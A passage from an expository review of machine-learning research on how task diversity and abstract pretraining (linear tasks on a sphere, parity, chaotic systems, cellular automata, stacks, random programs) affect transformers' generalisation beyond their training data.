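Turing completeness doesn't remove this limit either. A chain of thought gives the network more time, but with fixed weights and a fixed prompt it still computes only one function. Different prompts can produce different functions, but a prompt of a million tokens, at 17 bits per token, adds only about a millionth as many bits as the weights contain. Allowing errors doesn't help much. By a similar count, for most functions of 49 bits, anything this network can compute is wrong on more than 40% of inputs, while random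 guessing would be wrong on about 50%.

But almost all of these functions are useless. A typical function of 44 bits is a list of 17.6 trillion unrelated answers, and the only way to specify it is to write out nearly the whole list. People usually want functions such as checking whether one 22-bit number is larger than another. A few hundred logic gates can compute that, and the same method works for numbers with a million bits.

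Functions with short descriptions are also few enough that the weights could have a setting for each one. Fewer than 2^(*K*+1) functions have a description of at most *K* bits. A trillion bits is about as much text as 125,000 long books, and counting can't rule out that the settings of the 16 trillion bits of weights cover every function of 44 bits that someone could describe in that length.

It can't show that they do, either. Some functions with short programs need enormous networks to compute them in a single pass, as Blum's theorem implies. The fraction of all functions that a network can represent is also a poor measure of generality, because it gives every useless list as much weight as addition. The uniform average is a poor measure of learning for the same reason. Two networks might represent equally tiny fractions of all functions, even if one can compute nearly everything people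 care about and the other almost none of it.

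## How varied training tasks must be before a network learns a general rule

Counting functions can't show whether a network trained on narrow data learns a rule that works beyond it. To test this, researchers need a fully known set of tasks, so that they can choose exactly which ones to leave out of training. Goddard and colleagues use linear tasks, each defined by ten coefficients, that together form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. A transformer is given up to 50 examples of a task and has to infer the coefficients well enough to predict the next output. The training tasks come only from a cap that extends φ degrees from one pole of the sphere.

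### A threshold near 120°

The researchers trained one network for each of twelve cap sizes. Each network trained on about 7.4 million sequences, each with a newly drawn task, so the supply of tasks was practically unlimited. The data were narrow only because the tasks came from one region of the task space.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks from inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well across the whole sphere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. Adding random noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. Both figures are rough because the cap sizes tested were 15° apart. Networks with two, three and ten layers all had the same threshold.

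A network that never saw part of the sphere did as well there as one that had seen all of it. This is more surprising than a gradual improvement would have been, with performance outside the cap rising a little at each step and peaking only at 180°.

### How much of the sphere was missing

In ten dimensions, though, a 120° cap is nearly the whole sphere. The tasks at an angle θ from the pole form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, whose size is proportional to sin⁸ θ. The cap's share of all tasks is therefore

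∫₀^φ sin⁸ θ dθ / ∫₀^180° sin⁸ θ dθ.

Because sin⁸ θ is tiny except near 90°, most tasks lie close to the equator, so a cap covers few of them until it extends nearly that far.

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 10 dimensions | Share in 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.00007% | 1.7% |
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 78% | 63% |
| 120° | 94% | 75% |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% |

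The network trained on the narrow 45° cap stayed a specialist, and so did the one trained on the 105° cap, which covers 78% of the sphere. Networks became fully general only when training covered about 94% of the tasks, or more than 99% in the version with noise.

But the missing tasks were more than minor variations on the training tasks, since the far pole is 60° from the edge of a 120° cap. Goddard and colleagues also found the threshold at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the sphere left out.

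### The ideal learner never leaves the cap

Training rewards a network only for its predictions on tasks from the cap. The best predictor for these tasks is Bayesian. It starts with every task in the cap equally likely and every other task at probability zero, reweights the tasks by how well they fit the examples, and averages their predictions. Tasks that start at zero stay there, so if the examples come from a task outside the cap, the predictor ends up with whichever task inside the cap fits them best, however many examples it gets.

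If two tasks are an angle α apart, using one in place of the other gives an expected squared error of 2 − 2 cos α. For a 120° cap and a task at the far pole, α is 60° and the error is 1, the same as always answering 0. The trained network did much better than that, so it can't have found the best solution for its training distribution, and that is why it generalised to the whole sphere.

Goddard and colleagues also report that networks trained with caps of 45° or more generalize somewhat beyond the cap, because they beat the ideal learner on tasks near the far pole. This is weak evidence, since with a 45° cap the ideal learner's error there is more than 3, and a network that always answered 0 would also beat it. Better evidence of generality is that the same networks could handle coefficient vectors of length less than one, although every training task had length exactly one.

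Training may miss the optimum partly because a wide cap offers little reward for specialising. Knowing that a task lies in the 45° cap gives about 7 bits of information, but knowing that it lies in the 120° cap gives less than a tenth of a bit. Without noise, ten examples also determine all ten coefficients, so knowledge of the cap can improve only the first ten of the 50 predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the threshold stayed near 120°, even though a cap has to reach about 152° to cover 94% of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues had no theory that predicts the angle and left open what prior would produce the networks' behaviour.

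### What the specialist gains

Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule, doesn't favour any part of the sphere. The networks above the threshold performed about as well, except that their error didn't fall all the way to zero after ten noise-free examples. With only a few examples, the specialists did better than least squares on tasks from their own cap.

This advantage is large for a narrow cap. A predictor that always used the pole of a 15° cap as its coefficients would have an expected squared error of at most 0.07 without seeing any examples. Least squares, using the smallest coefficients that fit, has an expected error of 1 − *k*/10 after *k* noise-free examples, which is still 0.1 after nine. The specialist's advantage comes from a prior that suits the cap, which is the only kind of advantage the no-free-lunch theorem allows. The same prior leads to wrong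 predictions at the far pole.

Early in training, a network with a 45° cap specialised even more, using only the part of each input that points along the pole. It learned to use the other directions later. Given many examples, the 15° network did worse than least squares even inside its cap.

### Other kinds of rule

The change from specialist to generalist also appeared with nonlinear rules. When the outputs were yes or no instead of numbers, the threshold was about 135°. Goddard and colleagues then used tasks that were themselves neural networks with only 12 weights. When they drew each layer's weights from a separate sphere, the threshold was again about 135°.

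With all 12 weights drawn from a single sphere, it fell to about 60°. A 60° cap covers only 4% of that sphere, but angle is a poor measure of how much these tasks differ, so this may not be the broad result from narrow data that the linear experiments failed to produce. Near either pole, the output layer's weights are close to zero, so all the tasks there give outputs close to zero and resemble one another. The researchers' main comparison therefore extends only to 90° from the pole.

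Goddard and colleagues also restricted the inputs instead of the tasks, and found a less clear threshold at about 105°. All these tests used the same kind of relation between input and output in training and testing. The paper cites work by Steve Yadlowsky and others in which transformers largely failed when the kind of relation changed, even after varied training. A network that can find any ten coefficients has learned a general method for linear rules, and the experiment did not require it to learn more.

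### The number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied how many tasks a network needs to learn a general rule when the tasks can come from anywhere in the full range. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they drew a fixed list of eight-dimensional linear tasks from that range and trained a transformer on that list alone.

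When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner restricted to the list of training tasks. It based its predictions on the listed tasks that fitted the examples, so it predicted very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise and works for any task. To test whether the network had merely stored a blurred copy of a list too long to store exactly, the researchers compared it with a Bayesian learner whose list they had blurred by the best possible amount. The network still did better on new tasks.

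Training on more sequences per task pushed the network towards memorising the list of tasks when the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards the general method when it was longer. This is discouraging for narrow data, because a developer with too few tasks can make the network less general by training it on more examples of them.

The threshold rose only moderately with the number of dimensions. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 dimensions, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the network can't have succeeded by covering the space. Weight decay lowered the threshold, as one might expect if small weights favour short rules, but it also made the predictions less accurate. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising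 in several settings, including predicting draws from urns of coloured balls.

Goddard and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety. They trained 480 networks, using 12 cap sizes, ten list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and four runs of each combination. The results fall into three regimes:

- With too few tasks, the network memorised them and failed on new tasks even inside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, it could do new tasks inside the cap but not outside.
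- With many tasks from a wide cap, it could do new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

The border of the last regime runs diagonally across the diagram, so the result depends on both the number of tasks and their spread. The network did particularly badly when trained on a few tasks spread over a wide cap, because the tasks were too far apart for it to do well even on new tasks between them.

### Many tasks from one set of images

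A narrow source can sometimes supply thousands of different tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a new random matrix, used it to scramble the pixels of every image, and shuffled the ten labels. A digit's shape no longer revealed its label, so the network had to learn each new task from labelled examples in its input.

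In one experiment, a network trained on few tasks memorised them and gained nothing from the examples it was given. With more training tasks, it used the examples to recognise which of these tasks it was facing, and improved only on them. A sufficiently large network trained on at least 8,192 tasks learned from the examples even when the task was new.

After training only on digits, the network also learned to classify clothing in the Fashion-MNIST collection as well as a network trained on clothing. After seeing 99 labelled images, it classified the hundredth correctly 62% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 51% for a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached only 19%, against 15% for gradient descent. The scrambling had given the training tasks a variety that the original digits lacked. That variety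 was still limited, because every task was to sort images into ten groups from about a hundred examples.

### What the training tasks span

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) explains part of this with a theory of a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, trained on linear tasks from several overlapping subspaces. For example, if every training task lies in one of two planes that meet in a line, most directions in the surrounding three-dimensional space never occur in training, but each of them is a sum of directions that do. Kwon and colleagues prove that the trained network generalises to all such directions. The network can't generalise to a fourth dimension that no training task uses, and its error depends on how far a task tilts into that dimension. Their experiments suggest that this also holds for ordinary transformers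 and some nonlinear tasks.

By this account, some generalisation that looks out-of-distribution consists of new combinations of familiar directions. This fits a result by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), which Goddard and colleagues cite, that transformers fail on linear tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. But the account can't explain the 120° threshold. The tasks in even a 15° cap tilt away from its centre in every direction, so they already span all ten dimensions, yet the network trained on them remained a specialist. The account may fail here because the model of Kwon and colleagues makes every task as likely as its exact opposite, whereas a cap of less than 90° never contains both.

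Varied tasks can also speed up training. When networks learn tasks from examples, the loss often stays flat for a long time, then drops suddenly. Kwon and colleagues show that in their model, the network spends most of this flat stretch learning what the tasks have in common, and that training on a mixture of related tasks shortens it.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a similar simplified transformer. According to this formula, adding variety to the training tasks can reduce the error or increase it, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. For example, someone who only needs tasks from the 15° cap would lose accuracy by training on the whole sphere.

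### Tasks built from shared steps

A network may need far fewer training tasks if the tasks combine the same steps in different ways. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with parity tasks. Each task has a few secret positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s. The network sees solved examples and must give the answer for a new string.

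There are 45 tasks, one for each choice of two secret positions among ten. Transformers that gave only the final answer did little better than chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many of the other tasks they had trained on. When the examples also showed the running result after each secret position, the transformers solved the unseen tasks almost perfectly.

The intermediate results change what training has to cover. Suppose a task has *T* steps with *D* options at each, which makes *D*^*T* possible tasks. If a learner can learn each step separately, it needs to meet every option at every step, but not every combination. One random task misses a given option with probability 1 − 1/*D*, so the chance that *n* tasks all miss it is less than *e*^(−*n*/*D*). There are *DT* options altogether, so the chance that any is missing is below

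*DT* · *e*^(−*n*/*D*),

which falls to 1% at *n* = *D* ln(100*DT*). For 15 options and seven steps, that is 139 tasks. This is also the number in the theorem that Abedsoltan and colleagues prove for an ideal learner. Their transformers did about as well. With seven secret positions among 15, training on about 122 tasks gave more than 95% accuracy on the other 6,300 or so.

The researchers then chose which tasks to leave out of training. Each task uses three secret positions out of ten, written in ascending order, which gives 120 tasks. When they removed the eight tasks that contain both position 4 and position 6, the network still scored 96.2% on them. When they removed the 20 tasks with position 5 in the middle, it scored 45.6% on those, no better than guessing, even though it had trained on other tasks with position 5 at the beginning or end. So depending on which tasks are missing, a network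 can fail on a sixth of them after training on the rest, or succeed on thousands after training on 2% of them.

The method also worked for chains of additions and multiplications, where a few hundred training tasks were enough to generalize to a family of more than 33 million. For chains of word translations through several languages, a few hundred were enough for a family of about a million. But for parity and arithmetic, the researchers had divided each task into steps and shown the result of every step in the examples, and most narrow data doesn't include these intermediate results.

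### Chaotic systems

Physical systems offer a less artificial test. In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum, tiny differences in the starting position grow exponentially, which makes forecasting hard. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a small transformer to forecast such systems. They created new systems from 129 known chaotic ones by randomly changing parameters and having one system drive another, then kept about 20,000 that passed tests for chaos. They set aside 20 of the original systems, and all systems derived from them, for testing.

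Lai and colleagues built eight training sets of the same total size to separate variety from quantity. One contained about 156 systems with 128 starting points each, and another about 20,000 systems with one starting point each. The error on 9,300 unseen systems fell as the number of training systems rose. They describe a steady trend and report no threshold like the one on the sphere.

The version trained on all the systems could also forecast recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits without further training. Its forecasts were better than those of Chronos, a general forecasting model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same simulated systems. It also made useful forecasts of simulated fluid flow, which involves many more variables than the three in each of its training systems. On very long forecasts of the unseen simulated systems, it did better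 than the fine-tuned Chronos by one measure but not by another.

*ChaosNexus* (2025) reports a similar result for weather. Models trained on simulated chaotic systems forecast weather much better than models trained on a far larger collection of general time series. The smaller collection was narrower in subject but closer to the problem, and this kind of match matters in the formula of Letey and colleagues.

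### Language models and robots

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of training tasks affects a language model's performance on new ones. They wrote 400 programs, called verifiable environments, that each generate one kind of problem, such as Sudoku puzzles or lists to sort, and check the model's answers. They set aside 50 of these for testing and used reinforcement learning to train models on collections of up to 256 of the others. Models trained on larger collections consistently did better on the 50 unseen kinds of problem.

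Training on all 400 tasks raised one model's average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computation. The gains are modest, and the models had already been trained on a great deal of varied text, so only the last phase of training was narrow.

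Combining environments can partly replace writing new ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joined environments into longer problems and found that 50 environments combined this way gave results comparable to 300 used separately. In the parity result, too, new combinations of familiar steps substituted for new tasks.

In robot control, a model trained on too few tasks can fail to learn new ones. *Vintix* (2025) describes a model trained on 87 control tasks, many of them in simulated robotics. It was meant to learn new tasks by trial and error, without changing its weights. It improved on some tasks this way but couldn't yet handle significantly new ones. It did no better than random movements at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random at a task with a kettle. Earlier experiments with the same approach had used many more training tasks, though much simpler ones.

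## What transfers from training on artificial rules

Most of the experiments on task variety tested networks on new tasks of a familiar kind, such as other linear rules or other chaotic systems. Research on abstract pretraining tests transfer between less similar kinds of data, from the output of simple algorithms to English text, computer code or school mathematics. A network trained only to sort lists can't write a sentence, so researchers measure how well it learns from ordinary data afterwards.

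### One automaton per network

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran a very narrow version of this test, training each network on a single elementary cellular automaton. The networks used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers then froze each network's core and trained the rest on puzzles and chess. They measured each automaton's complexity by counting the distinct strings in its output, so repetitive patterns scored low.

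Networks trained on rules with more complex output generally did better on later tasks. Complexity had a correlation of 0.73 with learning speed on easy puzzles, in which squares change colour in a fixed order, and 0.39 on harder ones, in which shapes also turn and move. These two figures don't show whether complexity affected what a network could learn. For chess, the correlation between complexity and performance was 0.44. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows in the training data, the networks took much longer to learn the easy puzzles. The benefit therefore depends on how one row leads to the next, and not just on the patterns within rows.

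Networks trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the harder puzzles and on chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the output of such rules is too random to learn from, and that the best training data lie somewhere between order and chaos. But every elementary automaton is deterministic, and an eight-entry table predicts the next row of Rule 150 perfectly, as it does for any other rule. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells it depends on are 1, and Rule 105 always gives the opposite answer. Neural networks often have trouble learning parities like these, so the networks trained on these two rules may have had little to transfer because they learned the rules badly.

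The same eight-entry table makes all rows before the current one irrelevant. Yet networks trained on complex rules attended to the last ten rows more than networks trained on simple rules did. Zhang and colleagues think this needlessly elaborate method made the networks reusable. That is a reasonable guess, but attention to a row doesn't prove that the prediction depends on it. Training networks that can see only one row would test the idea directly.

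The experiment suggests that a frozen core is more useful if it was trained on complicated patterns than on dull ones. The researchers' broader conjecture, that exposure to complexity may be enough to create intelligence, has much less support. Jiang and colleagues describe the improvements as marginal but consistent. The researchers also tried Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Most of the networks couldn't get more than 20% of the moves right, although mathematicians have known a complete strategy since 1901 and it fits in a few lines of code.

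### A new rule for every sequence

A network trained on one automaton can store the rule in its weights. Lee, Han and colleagues prevented this by drawing a new rule for every training sequence (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026).

Each sequence shows a 12 × 12 grid of cells changing step by step. A cell has ten possible states, and its next state depends on the 3 × 3 block around it. The rule is a tiny, untrained neural network with random weights, used only to generate data. There are a billion possible 3 × 3 blocks, so each sequence shows only a tiny fraction of the cases its rule covers. To predict the next grid, the transformer has to infer from the earlier grids how the rule behaves.

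Many random rules are dull (the grid may freeze after a few steps, for example), so the researchers compressed every sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept only those that did not shrink below about half their size. They cut each grid into 36 squares of four cells and treated each of the 10,000 possible squares as a token. The full 164 million tokens, at 1,024 per sequence, cover about 160,000 different rules, and an ordinary processor can generate them within minutes.

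The data are narrow because they contain no language and come from one family of rules, but they vary widely within that family. Experiments with linear tasks suggest that this kind of variety makes a network more likely to learn a general method instead of memorizing its training tasks.

After this phase, the researchers reset the layers that read and write tokens, kept all the other weights, and trained the network on ordinary data. They report the results as perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. For models with 1.6 billion weights, the final figures were:

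| Ordinary data | Random start | Balanced brackets first | Web text first | Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 13.82 |
| Mathematical web pages | 8.11 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 7.70 |
| Computer code | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.84 |

Training on automata first lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. On code, brackets did almost as well, perhaps because code is full of nested brackets. The gain doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. On a collection of educational web pages, it grew from 4% to 6% when the researchers increased the model from 1.6 to 3 billion weights and the amount of text to match. The larger model reached the final perplexity of its randomly initialized counterpart 1.6 times as fast, even counting the automata tokens.

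Lee and colleagues were most surprised that starting training on automata worked better than starting on an equal amount of web text. But the model was then trained on nine billion tokens of web text anyway, so the extra 164 million added less than 2%. Stronger evidence comes from their comparison with a model that started on 1.6 billion tokens of text and kept its trained token layers. The automata model still had 5% lower perplexity.

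### Small gains on mathematics and code

Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, so Lee and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the ordinary model solved 36.6% of them in at least one of 32 attempts, and the model first trained on automata solved 37.9%. With a single attempt, they solved 3.8% and 4.4%, respectively. The differences are statistically significant but too small to notice in use.

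On BIG-bench Lite, a collection of mixed reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, while the score with one attempt fell slightly, from 15.4% to 15.0%. The gain with four attempts may partly reflect more varied answers, since a model whose answers vary more will find the right one more often in four tries, even if it is no more capable.

Neither the automata model nor the model that started with brackets did significantly better than the ordinary model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With 32 attempts, the ordinary model solved 13.9%, the automata model 13.8%, and the brackets model 14.3%. But on another set of simple Python problems, the automata model solved 21.5% in 32 attempts, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary model.

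### Induction heads

Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values between the two phases to find out which weights were responsible for the benefit. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance the most. For web text, keeping the feed-forward weights from the automata phase, which process each position separately, gave worse results than resetting them.

Attention consists of many heads, each of which selects earlier positions in its own way. One type, the induction head, continues patterns that have occurred before. Suppose a story mentions "Rosalind Vance" and later "Rosalind" again. At the second "Rosalind", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first one, and the network can then predict "Vance". The same mechanism works for any repeated sequence of tokens, not only names. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads are an important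 basis of in-context learning.

Lee and colleagues tested for induction heads by giving each network a random string of tokens followed by the same string again. They measured how strongly each head attended to the position where an induction head would attend, then subtracted its attention to that position when the second half was a different random string. They counted a head if its score was above 99% of the scores in untrained networks. Networks trained on automata had 22 times as many such heads as untrained networks. Because about 1% of heads in untrained networks pass by definition, this means roughly a fifth of the heads in the trained networks passed.

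The comparison is only with untrained networks. Networks trained on ordinary text also form induction heads, so the figure shows that a network can acquire this mechanism without any language, but it doesn't show that training on automata works better than training on text.

### Ruling out a better starting size

Training of any kind changes the typical size of a network's weights, and that alone might make later training easier. Lee and colleagues checked this with models of 400 million weights. A model trained from an ordinary random start reached a perplexity of 17.83 on web text. Starting from random weights with the same simple statistics as the automata-trained ones gave 17.77, and starting from a formula that imitates the attention patterns of trained transformers gave 17.81. Starting from the automata-trained weights gave 16.32, so the benefit must depend on how the weights are arranged.

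Jiang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with simpler algorithms. When they shuffled the symbols in the training sequences, the benefit disappeared, although each sequence still contained the same symbols. Performance also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Training a network with an explicit reward for concentrated attention didn't reproduce the gains, which suggests that abstract data does more than make attention more concentrated.

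They also found that the choice of algorithm matters. They pretrained very small transformers on one algorithm, trained them on a second task, and measured the percentage of output symbols that were correct:

| Starting weights | Retrieval from a list | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| Removing duplicates, all weights | 19 | 53 | 45 | 94 |
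| Removing duplicates, attention only | 89 | 81 | 54 | 98 |
| Rule 110, all weights | 11 | 70 | 91 | 77 |
| Attention from duplicates, feed-forward from Rule 110 | 94 | 80 | 83 | 99 |

Pretraining can do harm. Training a network to remove duplicates made it much worse at reversed addition, and most of what it had learned about retrieval was useful only after the researchers discarded its feed-forward weights. Rule 110 helped most with reversed addition, perhaps because each digit of the sum then depends only on two digits and a carry from the position just before, much as a cell depends on its neighbours. The universality of Rule 110 does not seem to have helped with retrieval. The best all-round network combined parts of two others, which suggests that pretraining teaches a collection of separate skills rather than one general ability.

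Jiang and colleagues got the best results on English by keeping only the feed-forward weights, while attention mattered more for pure code. Lee and colleagues, however, found that keeping the feed-forward weights was harmful for web text. The two teams used different abstract data and model sizes, so either finding may hold only for its own setting.

Jiang and colleagues needed only 2.1 million tokens of abstract data to reduce the amount of English text required for training, and adding more abstract data didn't always help. A code model with 124 million weights also solved a few simple Python problems after training on abstract data, while an otherwise identical model without that training solved none in up to 80 attempts.

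The best level of complexity seems to depend on what the network trains on next. Lee and colleagues grouped their automata by how far gzip could compress the output. Web text benefited most from the least compressible group, which shrank to no less than half its size, while code benefited most from sequences that shrank to between 30% and 40%. The ordinary data differ in a similar way, with gzip reducing the code collection to 32% of its size but the web and mathematics collections only to between 60% and 70%. With only a few groups to compare, the pattern is only suggestive, but it is evidence against the idea that more complexity is always better.

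### A stack helps and a queue does not

Shinnick and colleagues found an even finer distinction. Their abstract task uses a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The network reads a series of instructions to add or remove items, then has to list what is left. As a control, they used the same instructions with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed. If the instructions are to add A, add B, remove an item and add C, the stack ends up containing A and C, and the queue B and C.

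The stack and queue tasks look nearly identical, and after language training, networks trained on either one predicted text about equally well. But on questions that require several facts, the stack-trained networks did better than randomly initialized networks, while the queue-trained networks did worse. In another control, a network that tracked a stack but listed its contents in random order kept most of the benefit.

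One possible reason is that the queue task has a shortcut. Since the oldest items leave first, whatever remains is the most recent part of the list. If the instructions add 20 items and remove 12, the answer is the last eight items added. The network can count and copy without matching each removal to the item it removed. In a stack, each removal cancels one particular item, and finding that item depends on everything that happened in between. This would fit the finding that the stack helps consistently only with chained questions, in which each step needs the answer to the one before.

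An artificial task shows the effect on chains more clearly. The network reads ten links that form a ring, listed in random order, and must output the point it reaches after following one to four links from a given start. For example, if the links include *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*, three steps from *a* lead to *d*. Small networks trained on the stack and then on language learned to follow four links almost perfectly, while those trained only on language still made errors on four links at the end of the same training. When the researchers compared twelve kinds of abstract data on this task, including neural cellular automata, without any language training, the stack led to the fastest learning. This doesn't show that the stack is best in general, since other algorithms may help with other skills.

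### Why the order matters

Shinnick and colleagues also moved the stack phase to different points in training. The scores below are for models with 135 million weights, after fine-tuning on three sets of questions. They measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Order of training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
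| Language only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Stack, then language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Language, then stack | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

The network gains nothing if it is trained on the stack only after language. Inserting the stack phase partway through language training gave smaller gains than putting it first. The advantage of starting with the stack also lasted: when the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model at several points during 2.7 billion tokens of language training, the copies that had started with the stack did better at every point.

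Shinnick and colleagues conclude that abstract data changes the course of all later training. But the late phase may also fail because it damages what the network has learned from text. The bottom row shows results from the lowest of three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. At the highest rate, the MuSiQue score fell to 23.6. A late phase strong enough to teach the stack thoroughly may also erase some language, while a gentler one may teach too little. A phase at the start of training doesn't carry this risk, because the network hasn't learned any language yet.

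The gains weren't uniform even with the best order. In a model with 360 million weights, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA hardly changed. The researchers trained that model on language only once per setting, so they can't tell how much its results vary by chance.

### Random programs as training data

Bloem (2025) argues in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* that a network can learn something useful from data that a short program produced from random numbers, because a learner needs structure and computation can add it. This is consistent with a theorem of information theory that computation can't increase the information in a signal. A string of random characters already has as much information as a string of its length can hold, yet there is nothing in it to learn. Passing it through a randomly chosen program may lose information, but the result contains regularities.

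Bloem uses this idea to connect abstract pretraining with Solomonoff's prior, which gives every program some weight. Suppose that a generator picks a program *c* with probability *p*(*c*) and runs it on random bits. If *p*_*c*(*x*) is the probability that this program outputs the string *x*, the generator as a whole produces *x* with probability

*m*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · *p*_*c*(*x*).

By the same reasoning as for Solomonoff's prior, someone who predicts *x* with these probabilities loses at most log₂(1/*p*(*c*)) bits more than someone who knows which program produced it. If that program had a one in a million chance of being picked, the extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long *x* is. A network that learned the generator's probabilities perfectly would therefore predict the output of any program in the class almost as well as possible, even if that program was absent from its training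 data.

This doesn't violate the no-free-lunch theorem, because it assumes the data come from a program in the class. Bloem argues that a class can include almost anything people might want to analyse and still be practical to sample from. To broaden the class, he passes the output of one random program through another, then another. He proves that enough passes through random recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, cover everything a universal machine can produce in a given number of steps. But the upper bound on the extra loss grows with each pass.

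Bloem trained transformers on text-like strings from random recurrent networks and tested them on six simple datasets without further training. The transformers did better than chance on all six, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. On some of the datasets, they also beat a standard method that predicts each character from up to five characters before it. This is a rare case of a network trained only on artificial data doing something useful with other data straight away. However, a network can beat chance by exploiting a simple pattern found in almost any data. As Bloem notes, a character that is common at the beginning of a string is likely to be common at the end. When he trained the networks further on real data, they learned faster and generalised better than networks that started with random weights.

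The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee is weak for something like English. A program that writes convincing English must contain a great deal of knowledge, so a random draw would almost never produce it. If its probability were 2 to the power of minus one billion, the guarantee would allow a billion bits of extra loss. At 17 bits per token, that equals the loss from guessing at random on about 59 million tokens. The theory also concerns a wide mixture of programs, so it applies better to Lee and colleagues' automata than to a single stack task. It can't explain why a stack helps when a queue does not.

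### Epiplexity

Lee and colleagues also draw on *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper by Finzi and colleagues. Program length is a poor measure of what a network can learn from an automaton. A few lines of code describe all the data, but that description is enough only for an observer who can run the program for as long as necessary. Epiplexity instead measures complexity for observers with limited computing power.

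The Game of Life, an automaton on a square grid, has a rule that takes two sentences to state, but it produces gliders, small patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. An observer with plenty of time can find where a glider will be after 400 steps by applying the rule to every cell 400 times, while one with little time can notice the glider and work out that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally, provided it hits nothing. According to Lee and colleagues, Finzi and colleagues argue that a network of limited size has to learn such higher-level descriptions because it can't simulate everything. Learning to predict language may also favor higher-level descriptions, since nobody can predict a conversation from the physics of the speakers.

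One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this explanation badly. They trained some networks to predict the next row and others to predict the row five steps ahead. Applying the rule once is easy, so the first group had little need for higher-level descriptions. If that need made the training useful, the second group should have done better on later tasks, but the first group did better. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the five-step task might have been too hard for the networks to learn well.

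Lee and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which fits the evidence on induction heads better. In ordinary text, a network can reduce its loss for a long time by learning which words tend to occur together. In their automata data, every sequence follows a new hidden rule, so the network can't reduce its loss much without inferring the rule from the earlier grids. It may therefore develop the mechanisms for in-context learning before it sees any words. This would explain why starting with abstract data helps. It explains the stack results less well, because every stack sequence follows the same rule.

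### What still comes from language

None of these networks gained knowledge of the world from the abstract phase, because automata and stacks of arbitrary symbols contain no facts or grammar. The networks that answered questions that required combining several facts had first trained on billions of tokens of text and then on sample questions. In Lee and colleagues' largest run, the model trained on 98 billion tokens of text after the automata, about 600 times the number of automaton tokens.

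Lee and colleagues tested a network on web text after training it only on automata. They assigned each different token in a passage to one of the symbols the network knew, so it could recognise repetitions but not words. Its predictions of the text improved slightly early in the automata training, but further progress on automata then stopped carrying over to text. Training on text likewise improved predictions of automata only briefly.

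The researchers eventually want to do nearly all pretraining on artificial data and add a small, carefully chosen collection of text to supply meaning. So far, generating more automata hasn't been enough to achieve this. With ten states per cell, the gain in later language training peaked at a moderate number of automata tokens, but with two states it kept growing over the range they tested, even though those automata tend to be simpler. They don't yet know how to choose rules so that more data keeps helping, or whether the gains would persist over the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

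## What networks learn when part of the world is left out of their data

Abstract pretraining starts with almost no information about the world and adds language later. Other researchers instead start with ordinary data, leave out one part (every image, everything written after 1930, or every document on one subject), and test what the network can still do in that area.

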